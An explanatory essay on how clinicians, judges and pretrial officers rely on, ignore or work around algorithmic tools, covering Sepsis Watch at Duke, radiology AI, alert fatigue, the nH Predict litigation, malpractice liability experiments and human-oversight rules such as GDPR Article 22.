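Duke University's health system in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool that estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis. Duke assigned rapid response nurses from the cardiac intensive care unit to monitor the tool's scores, and they began reviewing patients on 5 November 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. When a patient's risk looked high, the nurse contacted the emergency physician.

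This reversed the usual direction of advice, because a nurse in one department was now prompting a physician in another about a patient whom the physician might have examined and the nurse had not. Some physicians were indifferent or suspicious. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes nurse practitioner Dina Sarro on what happened when they asked why the tool had flagged someone: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

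Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* explains how the nurses made the warnings acceptable, for example by using their knowledge of the team's schedules. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair" work because the tool had disrupted working relationships that somebody then had to mend.

Hospital records would normally show the score and any treatment that followed, but not that a nurse had chosen a good moment to call or persuaded a sceptical physician to take another look. Evaluators relying on those records could therefore credit the software with results that depended on the nurses. Another hospital that installed the same software but gave no one time to make the calls might benefit much less.

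The evidence for this account is detailed but narrow. Elish (2018) reports about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke. She was collaborating with the team that built the tool and co-authored their paper, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). The collaboration gave her good access, but an outsider might have seen some things differently. She could describe what the nurses did from her fieldwork, but could not estimate how many patients would have gone untreated without them.

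### Which radiologists looked into a disagreement?

At Duke, the nurse who had called heard the physicians' doubts, but a radiologist who sees an AI result on a screen has nobody to ask. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines how radiologists at a large US teaching hospital deal with this. The researchers observed 40 radiologists in three departments for more than 500 hours over ten months, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

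Each of the three departments had its own AI tool, and the radiologists in all of them formed an opinion before they looked at the AI's result. The tools provided no explanation for their results, and each tool's results differed from the radiologists' opinions in most of the cases observed. Radiologists responded to these differences very differently from one department to another.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
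|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan with many thin slices | Mammograms, with ultrasound for some patients | One X-ray of the hand and wrist |
| AI output | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigate, then often revise the diagnosis | Look briefly, then dismiss the result | Look at the same X-ray again and keep the first answer |

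The lung radiologists zoomed in on the area the AI had circled and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. They changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones to see whether the spot had grown. In one case, the AI marked three areas that the radiologist had not identified as nodules. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another radiologist put a case aside when the AI results failed to load, and reluctantly finished the report after learning that the system was down.

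The breast radiologists had less time. Each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending under three minutes on each case. An extra 30 seconds on the AI's marks for each of 100 patients would have added 50 minutes to the day. After years of checking marks that turned out to be unimportant, the radiologists also believed the effort was not worthwhile.

Radiologists assess bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, by comparing an X-ray with standard images in a textbook, which has one image for each year of age. A result from the algorithm such as "11 years 8 months" gave them nothing to examine, because the algorithm did not show which bones it had used and the textbook had no image for that age. The technology existed to map the parts of the X-ray that most influenced this algorithm's result, but the hospital's version did not include it.

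Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals do not engage with a tool's results, what looks like collaboration is close to automation. This is true of a radiologist who accepts every result without thinking. But the breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored the AI, so in practice they made the diagnosis alone rather than automating it. A hospital in that position has paid for advice that takes up time and rarely changes anything.

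Engaging with the AI did not necessarily make the lung radiologists more accurate. The researchers could not determine who had been right because they lacked long-term health records. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal's team, radiologists considered the AI's predictions but combined them badly with their own readings.

### What fieldwork can show about causes

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung radiologists investigated disagreements: the AI reduced their uncertainty, they had enough time, and their scans let them look at a suspicious area in many ways. All three are plausible, but we cannot tell from the study how much each mattered, because it covered only three departments and they differed in several respects. With twice as long per case, the breast radiologists might investigate more, or they might still consider the AI's marks useless.

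The observations count against some other explanations for the difference between the departments. Attitudes to AI were similar in all three, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. A rule about forming an opinion before seeing the tool's output can't explain the difference either, because everyone followed it.

Fieldwork can show the order in which things happened, what people did when nobody had set them a task, and the reasons they gave. A single good counterexample can also disprove a general claim. For example, if identical scanners led to different divisions of labour, the scanner alone did not determine the result. Fieldwork is much weaker at measuring an effect's size or how common it is elsewhere. People may also behave differently while a researcher is watching, or explain a habit with a reason they thought of afterwards.

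Even detailed observations can support more than one causal explanation. *Same technology, different outcome?* reanalyses Barley's data in three ways. To isolate one cause, a hospital would have to vary it deliberately, for instance by randomly assigning some radiologists fewer cases per day while everyone kept the same tool. Fieldwork helps to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Too many alerts

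Hospitals tend to add alerts one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until clinicians receive more than they can consider. The result is usually called alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, but a clinician who has dismissed many unimportant warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

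Alert fatigue could arise because clinicians have too much to think about at once, or because they stop noticing an alert after seeing it many times. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of both in the records of 112 US primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But seeing more patients was not by itself associated with lower acceptance, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

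As a hypothetical example, suppose clinicians accept the reminder in half of visits that have only one, and the acceptance rate falls by 30% with each additional reminder.

| Reminders in a visit | Share accepted | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 24.5% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.60 |

From the fourth reminder onwards, each added reminder lowers the total number accepted, even if it is useful in itself. A committee that approves alerts one by one would miss this, because it would judge the fourth reminder on its own merits and ignore the attention it takes from the other three. The real turning point may be later or may not exist. Patients with many reminders are often sicker and have more complicated visits, which could explain part of the drop that Ancker's team found.

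Removing repeats seems the safest first step. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders in that study were repeats for the same patient within a year. But a hospital should check whether anything has changed since the first alert, because muting repeats can also suppress true warnings, as in the Boston sepsis simulation.

### A risk tool that judges ignored

Court staff also disregard tools, sometimes deliberately. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared criminal courts with newsrooms that used software to track their readers. In both settings, the algorithms' actual effects differed from what managers intended. Staff limited a tool's influence by stalling, gaming it or criticising it openly. Christin told Stanford News that technology changes things but may not always change them as much as people think (*Stanford scholar analyzes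 responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*).

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found that distrust of algorithms did not fully explain why judges in Pennsylvania ignored a risk assessment instrument that the state introduced for sentencing in July 2020. She interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case where it had affected what they did.

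The instrument gives each defendant a score from 0 to 18, but judges do not see the score. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form as a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report, in which a probation officer describes the defendant's background. The commission hoped these reports would help judges find people suitable for alternatives to prison.

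The tool was meant to influence sentences through reports that judges ordered, but the judges did not want to change when they ordered them. Some ordered them for every trial case and others almost never did. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, and in many counties a judge could learn most of what they contained by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or longer, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep that person in jail for an extra two months.

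Its design resulted from a political compromise. The legislature had required the commission to create an instrument, but more than 100 people and organisations testified about it, nearly all critically. The commission responded by removing the most controversial features, including a display that showed judges the risk score. This addressed some fears about how the score might be used, but left judges with a label that told them very little. More than half of the judges said they would have preferred different information, such as how various sentences affect reoffending.

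Many did not know what the tool was or where to find it. One judge was so sure the county had no such tool that they phoned their supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Another judge was attending a judicial training session by video while Pruss interviewed them.

Distrust also played a part. About half of the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Pruss considers distrust secondary because judges usually raised these concerns only when she asked follow-up questions, and because even an enthusiastic supporter of risk assessment preferred another instrument. It is hard to be sure which reason mattered most, because people do not always mention their main reason first.

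The evidence that judges ignored the tool is stronger than the evidence for why they did. Only 17% of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss discloses that she has campaigned against such technology, which might have influenced her interpretation but not the commission's figures.

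### Discretion moves out of public view

If a court limits how often staff may override a score, staff may find less visible ways to influence the decision. Brayne and Christin compared police officers and legal professionals who used predictive algorithms. Both groups resented the tools because they feared losing skills and being supervised more closely by managers. They responded by dragging their feet or obscuring the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

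Pretrial officers in Virginia interview defendants in jail, complete a risk assessment and send the court a recommendation on release. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. The risk assessment she studied in Virginia is separate from the state's sentencing tool.

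Virginia's guidelines tell officers to override no more than 15% of the instrument's recommendations and to explain each override in writing. But officers also decide how to answer the questions that produce the score. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, he would change the answers about employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually did not, but when it did, he sometimes kept the new answers. Officers can also leave the recommendation unchanged and describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report, which does not count towards the limit.

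Suppose an officer disagrees with the instrument in 25 of 100 cases. The officer formally overrides 15 recommendations, changes the answers in five cases and writes a persuasive note in the other five. The state's records would show 85% compliance, although the officer tried to change the result in 25 cases. The changed answers would also distort any later study of the instrument, because researchers would treat them as facts about the defendants.

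Some variation is unintentional. One officer counted a defendant as employed if they worked at least 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. Jail staff could also affect the assessment before any interview took place. Pretrial officers suspected that some guards falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview to avoid having to arrange it. A judge may then interpret the missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

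Fear of blame affects officers as well as the judges Albright studied. One officer said he recommended against bond in rape cases whatever the instrument advised, so that he could not be blamed for a later crime. He wanted the judge to overrule him. But the judge may take the recommendation as the considered opinion of someone who has met the defendant. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, notes that pretrial hearings last two to five minutes, so the judge has little time to discover that the officer was relying on the court to correct him.

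A state can reduce this hidden discretion by centralising the work. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres and uses an instrument that needs no interview, but its officers still write reports that can emphasise facts in favour of release or detention. Closer control also has a drawback, since an officer may have good reason to treat an unusual case differently. Riley's interviews show that these practices exist and how they work, but not how often officers use them or whether they make recommendations better or worse.

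### When a prediction becomes a target

Managers can also push staff to follow a tool too closely. This is the central accusation about nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which the US insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The accusation concerns patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US public insurance programme for older people.

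STAT, a health news outlet, reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises the report and UnitedHealth's reply that it uses the tool only as a guide.

One percent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to the average across an employee's patients, one patient could stay longer than predicted only if others left early. Either way, employees would have a reason to make stays match the prediction instead of asking whether the prediction suited the patient. The tool would also look more accurate than it was, because when coverage ended on the predicted day and a patient could not afford to stay, the recorded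 stay would match the prediction.

The claim that UnitedHealth used the tool in this way remains unproven. Former patients and their families filed a proposed class action in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records that in February 2025 the judge allowed only the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. Those claims depend on plan documents which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The central question is therefore who made the decisions, and a jury could answer it without determining whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

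The most informative ruling so far is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026). The magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, but not the tool's source code or data. The employment records are more relevant to the alleged target, because they could show whether it existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

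UnitedHealth told the court that the idea that nH Predict is used to make coverage determinations is a "faulty premise", and the judge left that question for later. Her order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegation, but other changes in policy or staffing could also have caused it, and the rate alone does not show how many denials were wrong.

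A trial is at least a year away. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Some of these dates may have changed. According to a *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the judge extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. She also let UnitedHealth amend its defence. The plaintiffs had objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company raised the filed-rate doctrine more than a year late. This doctrine can prevent courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.

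### Support when the tool is wrong

Clinicians cannot test all the tools they use, so they often have to trust whoever approved them. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they used AI.

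AI experts emphasised the tools' technical characteristics and performance figures, while clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their own work. For example, an AUC of 0.86 is little help to a nurse deciding whether to wake a physician at 3 a.m.

Mingels cannot establish how common the lack of support is from only 16 interviews, which were originally conducted to study what information people needed. The concern still matters, because relying on an institution is reasonable only if the institution would notice when a tool fails. Individual clinicians may well not notice, as the German heart-sound experiment showed. If 20 clinicians report in the same week that they disagree with a tool more often than usual, the hospital has good reason to investigate. That can happen only if the hospital has given clinicians a way to report disagreements and given someone time to read the reports.

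## How do standards of care and liability affect reliance on a tool?

A patient who suffers harm because a clinician followed a faulty tool, or rejected a sound one, can sue for negligence. The patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that a court can compensate. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty, so most disputes are about breach and causation. To decide whether there was a breach, the court compares what the clinician did with the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done with the same resources. A bad outcome is therefore not enough to prove a breach.

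US courts have traditionally based this standard on custom, meaning what other physicians normally do, and have relied on expert witnesses to describe it. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies such a standard to a physician who receives AI advice. Its example is a woman who needs chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. In the version that later experiments used, the customary dose is 900 mg every three weeks, and the tool recommends either that or 4,500 mg. The table assumes that the wrong dose always injures the patient.

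| | Tool recommends the customary dose | Tool recommends the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, physician follows it | No injury | No injury |
| Tool right, physician rejects it | Injury, physician probably liable | Injury, physician probably not liable |
| Tool wrong, physician follows it | Injury, physician probably not liable | Injury, physician probably liable |
| Tool wrong, physician rejects it | No injury | No injury |

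A physician is liable only when an unusual dose harms the patient, regardless of what the tool advised. A physician who wants to avoid liability should therefore always give the customary dose and use the tool's advice at most as confirmation. Gerke still described this as the safest approach when she spoke to Medical Economics (2025).

### When the safer choice in court is worse for patients

Suppose a tool recommends the unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A physician who always follows it injures 20 patients and may be liable to all of them, while one who always gives the customary dose injures 80 and is liable to none. The rule therefore gives physicians an incentive to choose the customary dose, even though it injures four times as many patients.

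Years later, most physicians may follow the tool, making its recommendations the custom. Suppose the patients have changed by then and the tool is right about only 30 in 100. Following it injures 70 patients, but the physician is not liable. A physician who notices the problem and returns to the old dose injures 30, but may have to compensate all of them.

It is less certain that physicians will become liable for rejecting a tool's advice. Many US courts protect a physician who follows a respectable minority of the profession, so the old dose would remain defensible for some time after most colleagues had abandoned it. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues predict that relying on AI will become a defence well before rejecting its advice makes a physician liable, which would leave a period when a physician could defend either choice.

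Custom is also becoming less decisive. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) summarises a revision that the institute, an influential private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved in 2024. The revision defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent in comparable circumstances, and lets juries find that a customary practice falls short. Under this standard, a physician who rejected good advice and gave the customary dose would be less protected from liability than the table suggests. But states may adopt the revision at different times or only in part, and many courts will keep relying heavily on customary practice for now.

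### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

Negligence cases about medical AI are still too rare to show how juries decide them, so researchers present invented cases to members of the public. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes one such experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after the warning and missed the bleed both times.

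Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 53% when the radiologist did two. If the groups were equal in size, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The experiment cannot show whether participants gave the radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

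A procedure that impresses jurors may not help patients. In the German heart-sound experiment, judging first did not make people more accurate. A hospital could pay for second readings and do better in court while still missing as many bleeds.

An earlier experiment by much of the same team included a version without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants sided with the patient in just over 56% of cases when nobody mentioned AI, and in 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too. When the AI had found it, the share was nearly 75%. The study also tested a missed cancer, with 652 participants in one group and 682 in the other, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

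These jurors judged a single scan on which the AI was right. A radiologist sees all of the tool's warnings, and if most of them are false, dismissing one may have been reasonable at the time. Information about the tool's errors can correct some of this hindsight bias. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Jurors who were given error rates were also less severe towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital that measured its tool's errors on its own patients would have better evidence than one with only the manufacturer's figures.

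Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they do and are wrong, the patient's lawyers will use it against them. Accepting a false warning usually means a further scan and some anxiety for the patient, which are much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability may therefore lead radiologists to accept warnings they doubt.

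### Accepting or rejecting an unusual dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the chemotherapy example on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions, all ending in harm to the patient, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new samples.

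| Tool's advice and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Customary dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

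The physicians in the first and last rows both gave the customary dose, but in 2020 the one who had rejected the tool's advice was rated more than a point lower. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people give a physician credit both for customary care and for following the tool. Contrary to the custom-based analysis, a physician who receives unusual advice therefore gains no clear protection by rejecting it.

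Tacconelli and colleagues found the same ranking among Americans three years later and called it a successful replication, but the effect was much smaller. Rejecting the customary advice lowered the physician's score by 1.9 points in the first study and by 0.7 in the second.

The German physicians' judgments matter because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether there was a breach. Tacconelli and colleagues think these physicians also gave credit both for following custom and for following the tool. But the physicians rated following the tool almost identically for the two doses, which fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that they cared mainly about whether their colleague had followed it. With only 248 physicians across four versions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of custom.

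A rating of 4.55 in an experiment may not predict a verdict, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them. These experiments measure how people judge physicians, not how physicians respond to the risk of liability. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, argue that physicians would rely on AI more if the law shielded them when they used it, even where its advice seemed counterintuitive. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' attitudes, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability.

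### How a tool becomes part of the standard

A tool can become part of the standard of care without a decision by any legislature or court. If enough radiologists use a bleed detector, an expert witness can truthfully testify that competent radiologists use one. Wide use doesn't show that a tool helps patients, though, and few authorised AI devices have been tested in a trial that measured patient outcomes.

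A professional society can speed this up by recommending a tool in a practice guideline. The American Law Institute's revision gives evidence-based guidelines more weight, though it leaves open how courts should treat poor ones. Accreditation could have a similar effect. If an accrediting body checked whether hospitals used a sepsis tool, a hospital without one would have to explain why to the inspectors and perhaps later to a jury.

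Hospital policy affects clinicians more directly. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) interviewed ten physicians about AI systems that explain their advice. One said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". All ten worried that colleagues would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could be negligent. One was unsure how to document decisions about AI advice because of the legal implications, and another feared that a record of accepting or rejecting the advice could affect their liability.

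Software settings determine whether a record of the AI's findings exists. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store these findings with the images. If a patient later sues over a missed tumour, the lawyers can see that the AI marked it. Unless the system also recorded why the radiologist dismissed the mark, they can't tell from the record whether the decision was careful or careless.

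A standard of care can require clinicians to use a tool without requiring them to follow its output. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for failing to use an accurate tool that would have prevented a mistake. A physician who consulted the tool, examined the patient again and recorded a good reason for disagreeing would have met a duty to use it. A hospital policy that treated every disagreement as a violation would go much further, and would discourage physicians from overriding the tool when it is wrong.

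### Does clinical software work like law?

Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, argues that clinical AI already functions as medical regulation. Aiersilan draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which means that software can restrict what people do as firmly as a statute. Developers choose the training data, which errors to penalise most in training, and how results appear on screen. These choices direct a physician's attention and so, Aiersilan argues, help set the standard of care.

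Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Directional AI Advice*. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China, they randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before the patients saw a physician. The chatbot attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (from 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from 23%).

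Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on those who did was probably much larger. Chen and colleagues estimate that using it reduced prescribing by 27 points and increased testing by 16 points.

They attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a company runs more legal risk by recommending a drug than a test. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal harm among their objectives. But the experiment did not vary the developer's liability, and a careful doctor might also warn patients about unnecessary antibiotics. The experiment shows that a consistent slant in software can change treatment, but not how much of the slant came from liability.

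The result supports a weaker claim than Aiersilan's. The effects were concentrated among physicians who said they were open to patients' input and largely absent among those who stressed their own authority, whereas a law would also have bound physicians who disagreed with it. Physicians did not change how they treated patients without the chatbot, and the differences between physicians disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

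Clinicians can disregard software even when it requires them to respond. The clinical officers in Kenya had to acknowledge every red alert, but they fully followed less than a fifth of them. Software built into the medical record might still influence physicians more than the chatbot, which advised patients and had no power over physicians. Software comes closest to law when someone with authority enforces its output, for example by setting a target for employees or punishing overrides. In that case, a manager has made the rule and could change it without changing the code.

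### Who takes the blame?

Aiersilan proposes treating the physician and the AI together as the unit responsible for a diagnosis. But an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or owe damages. Unless another rule made the hospital or the developer liable too, the physician would owe all the damages for the pair's mistakes.

Elish, who studied the sepsis nurses at Duke, calls this kind of outcome a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In her comparison, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. For example, a radiologist might read more than 100 mammograms a day with a tool that gives no reasons. The hospital chose the tool, its threshold and the workload, but the radiologist could be blamed for an error because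 they signed the report.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how people divide blame when they cannot assign it to the AI. Its 199 US participants divided fault in invented cases, such as a weight-loss plan that caused harm and a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first they could blame the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that provided it or the AI, and 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

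Suppose a participant had assigned 40% of the fault to the company, 20% to the user, 10% to the victim and 30% to the AI. If the company takes over the AI's share, its fault rises to 70%. If the participant instead divides the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, the company has 57%, the user 29% and the victim 14%. On a loss of $100,000, the victim's compensation then falls from $90,000 to about $86,000, even though there is no new evidence about what the victim did.

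Depending on how the researchers defined a shift in blame, some of the AI's blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI. The wide range makes it hard to say how serious the problem is. The cases were not medical, and a user may deserve more blame than a clinician who has to use whatever the hospital buys. Still, the result shows that blame for an AI system does not automatically pass to the company behind it.

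Surveys suggest that clinicians have reason to worry about being blamed when AI-assisted care causes harm. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of AI in facial surgery, summarises research in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for such harm, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. It also cites experiments in which people blamed institutions more when AI was involved, so clinicians do not always take all the blame.

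### The case for keeping clinicians accountable

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Even if a diagnosis has a correct answer, choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. A frail patient may reasonably refuse an operation that the guidelines recommend. Someone has to be accountable for departing from the guidelines, and Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who accepts that responsibility weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

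Their argument is a strong account of what patients need from a doctor, but a weaker reason to make the doctor pay for a tool's failure. Having a stake in the outcome can improve a decision but can also distort it, as may happen when radiologists accept doubtful warnings or judges fear blame for releasing someone.

Parsons and Rodman also write that accountability "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision", a condition that many workplaces fail to meet. A doctor with 15 minutes and access to the patient can reason about whether to operate. A radiologist with 100 mammograms to read can do much less, and holding them solely responsible would create a moral crumple zone. A lawyer can check every citation in a brief, so it is fairer to hold lawyers responsible for their citations, whatever tool they used.

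### Sharing liability

At present, most legal experts consider the clinician responsible when AI only assists. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that responsibility could shift towards the manufacturer as tools leave less room for human judgment, for example when a tool filters out scans it classifies as clear and the clinician never sees them.

In principle, injured patients can already sue developers under product liability law, which can make a company liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning even if it took reasonable care. US courts have mostly hesitated to apply this law to healthcare software, partly because a clinician makes the final decision. Developers therefore have a financial interest in keeping a person in the process, even if that person can contribute little.

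A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, but many US hospital physicians are independent contractors. Patients could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or maintaining the tool. *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2023) proposes a broader rule, enterprise liability, under which a hospital would pay for negligent injuries anywhere within its system. If a developer withheld information that the hospital needed to adapt and monitor the tool, liability would move to the developer.

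The best argument for this rule is that a tool's performance varies from place to place. The sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals to catch the same share of cases. An individual physician cannot measure this variation, and a distant developer may not notice it, but a hospital can check its own results. It can also pay for second readings or give each radiologist fewer scans. If only the radiologist is liable, the hospital has less reason to spend money on either.

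Enterprise liability has drawbacks. A small hospital may lack the staff to test its tools, even with full information from the developer. A hospital that pays for every negligent injury may also try to protect itself by ordering clinicians to follow the tool, which would reduce useful overrides along with harmful ones.

When several parties are at fault, liability rules also determine who bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Suppose a patient loses $100,000 and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the developer and 10% to the physician. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so the patient goes uncompensated for $30,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from the hospital, which must then try to recover the developer's share.

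Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, because it would protect victims when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who cannot pay. The rule could be harsh on the physician in this example, who might have to pay all the damages despite being only 10% at fault. Some states therefore apply it only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, such as 51%. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but it covers discrimination claims about automated decisions, not malpractice.

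Contracts can change who ultimately pays under any of these rules. A developer may insist that a hospital reimburse it for any damages, and a small hospital may have little power to refuse. Digital Diagnostics, by contrast, accepts liability for injuries caused by its tool for detecting diabetic eye disease and carries malpractice insurance to cover them.

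## Does requiring human review protect the people affected?

Liability rules determine who pays after a tool has contributed to an injury. Lawmakers and courts have also tried to prevent such injuries by requiring human oversight, meaning that a person can monitor, correct or stop a tool in individual cases. The main oversight rules differ in which tools they cover and what they require of the reviewer.

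### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

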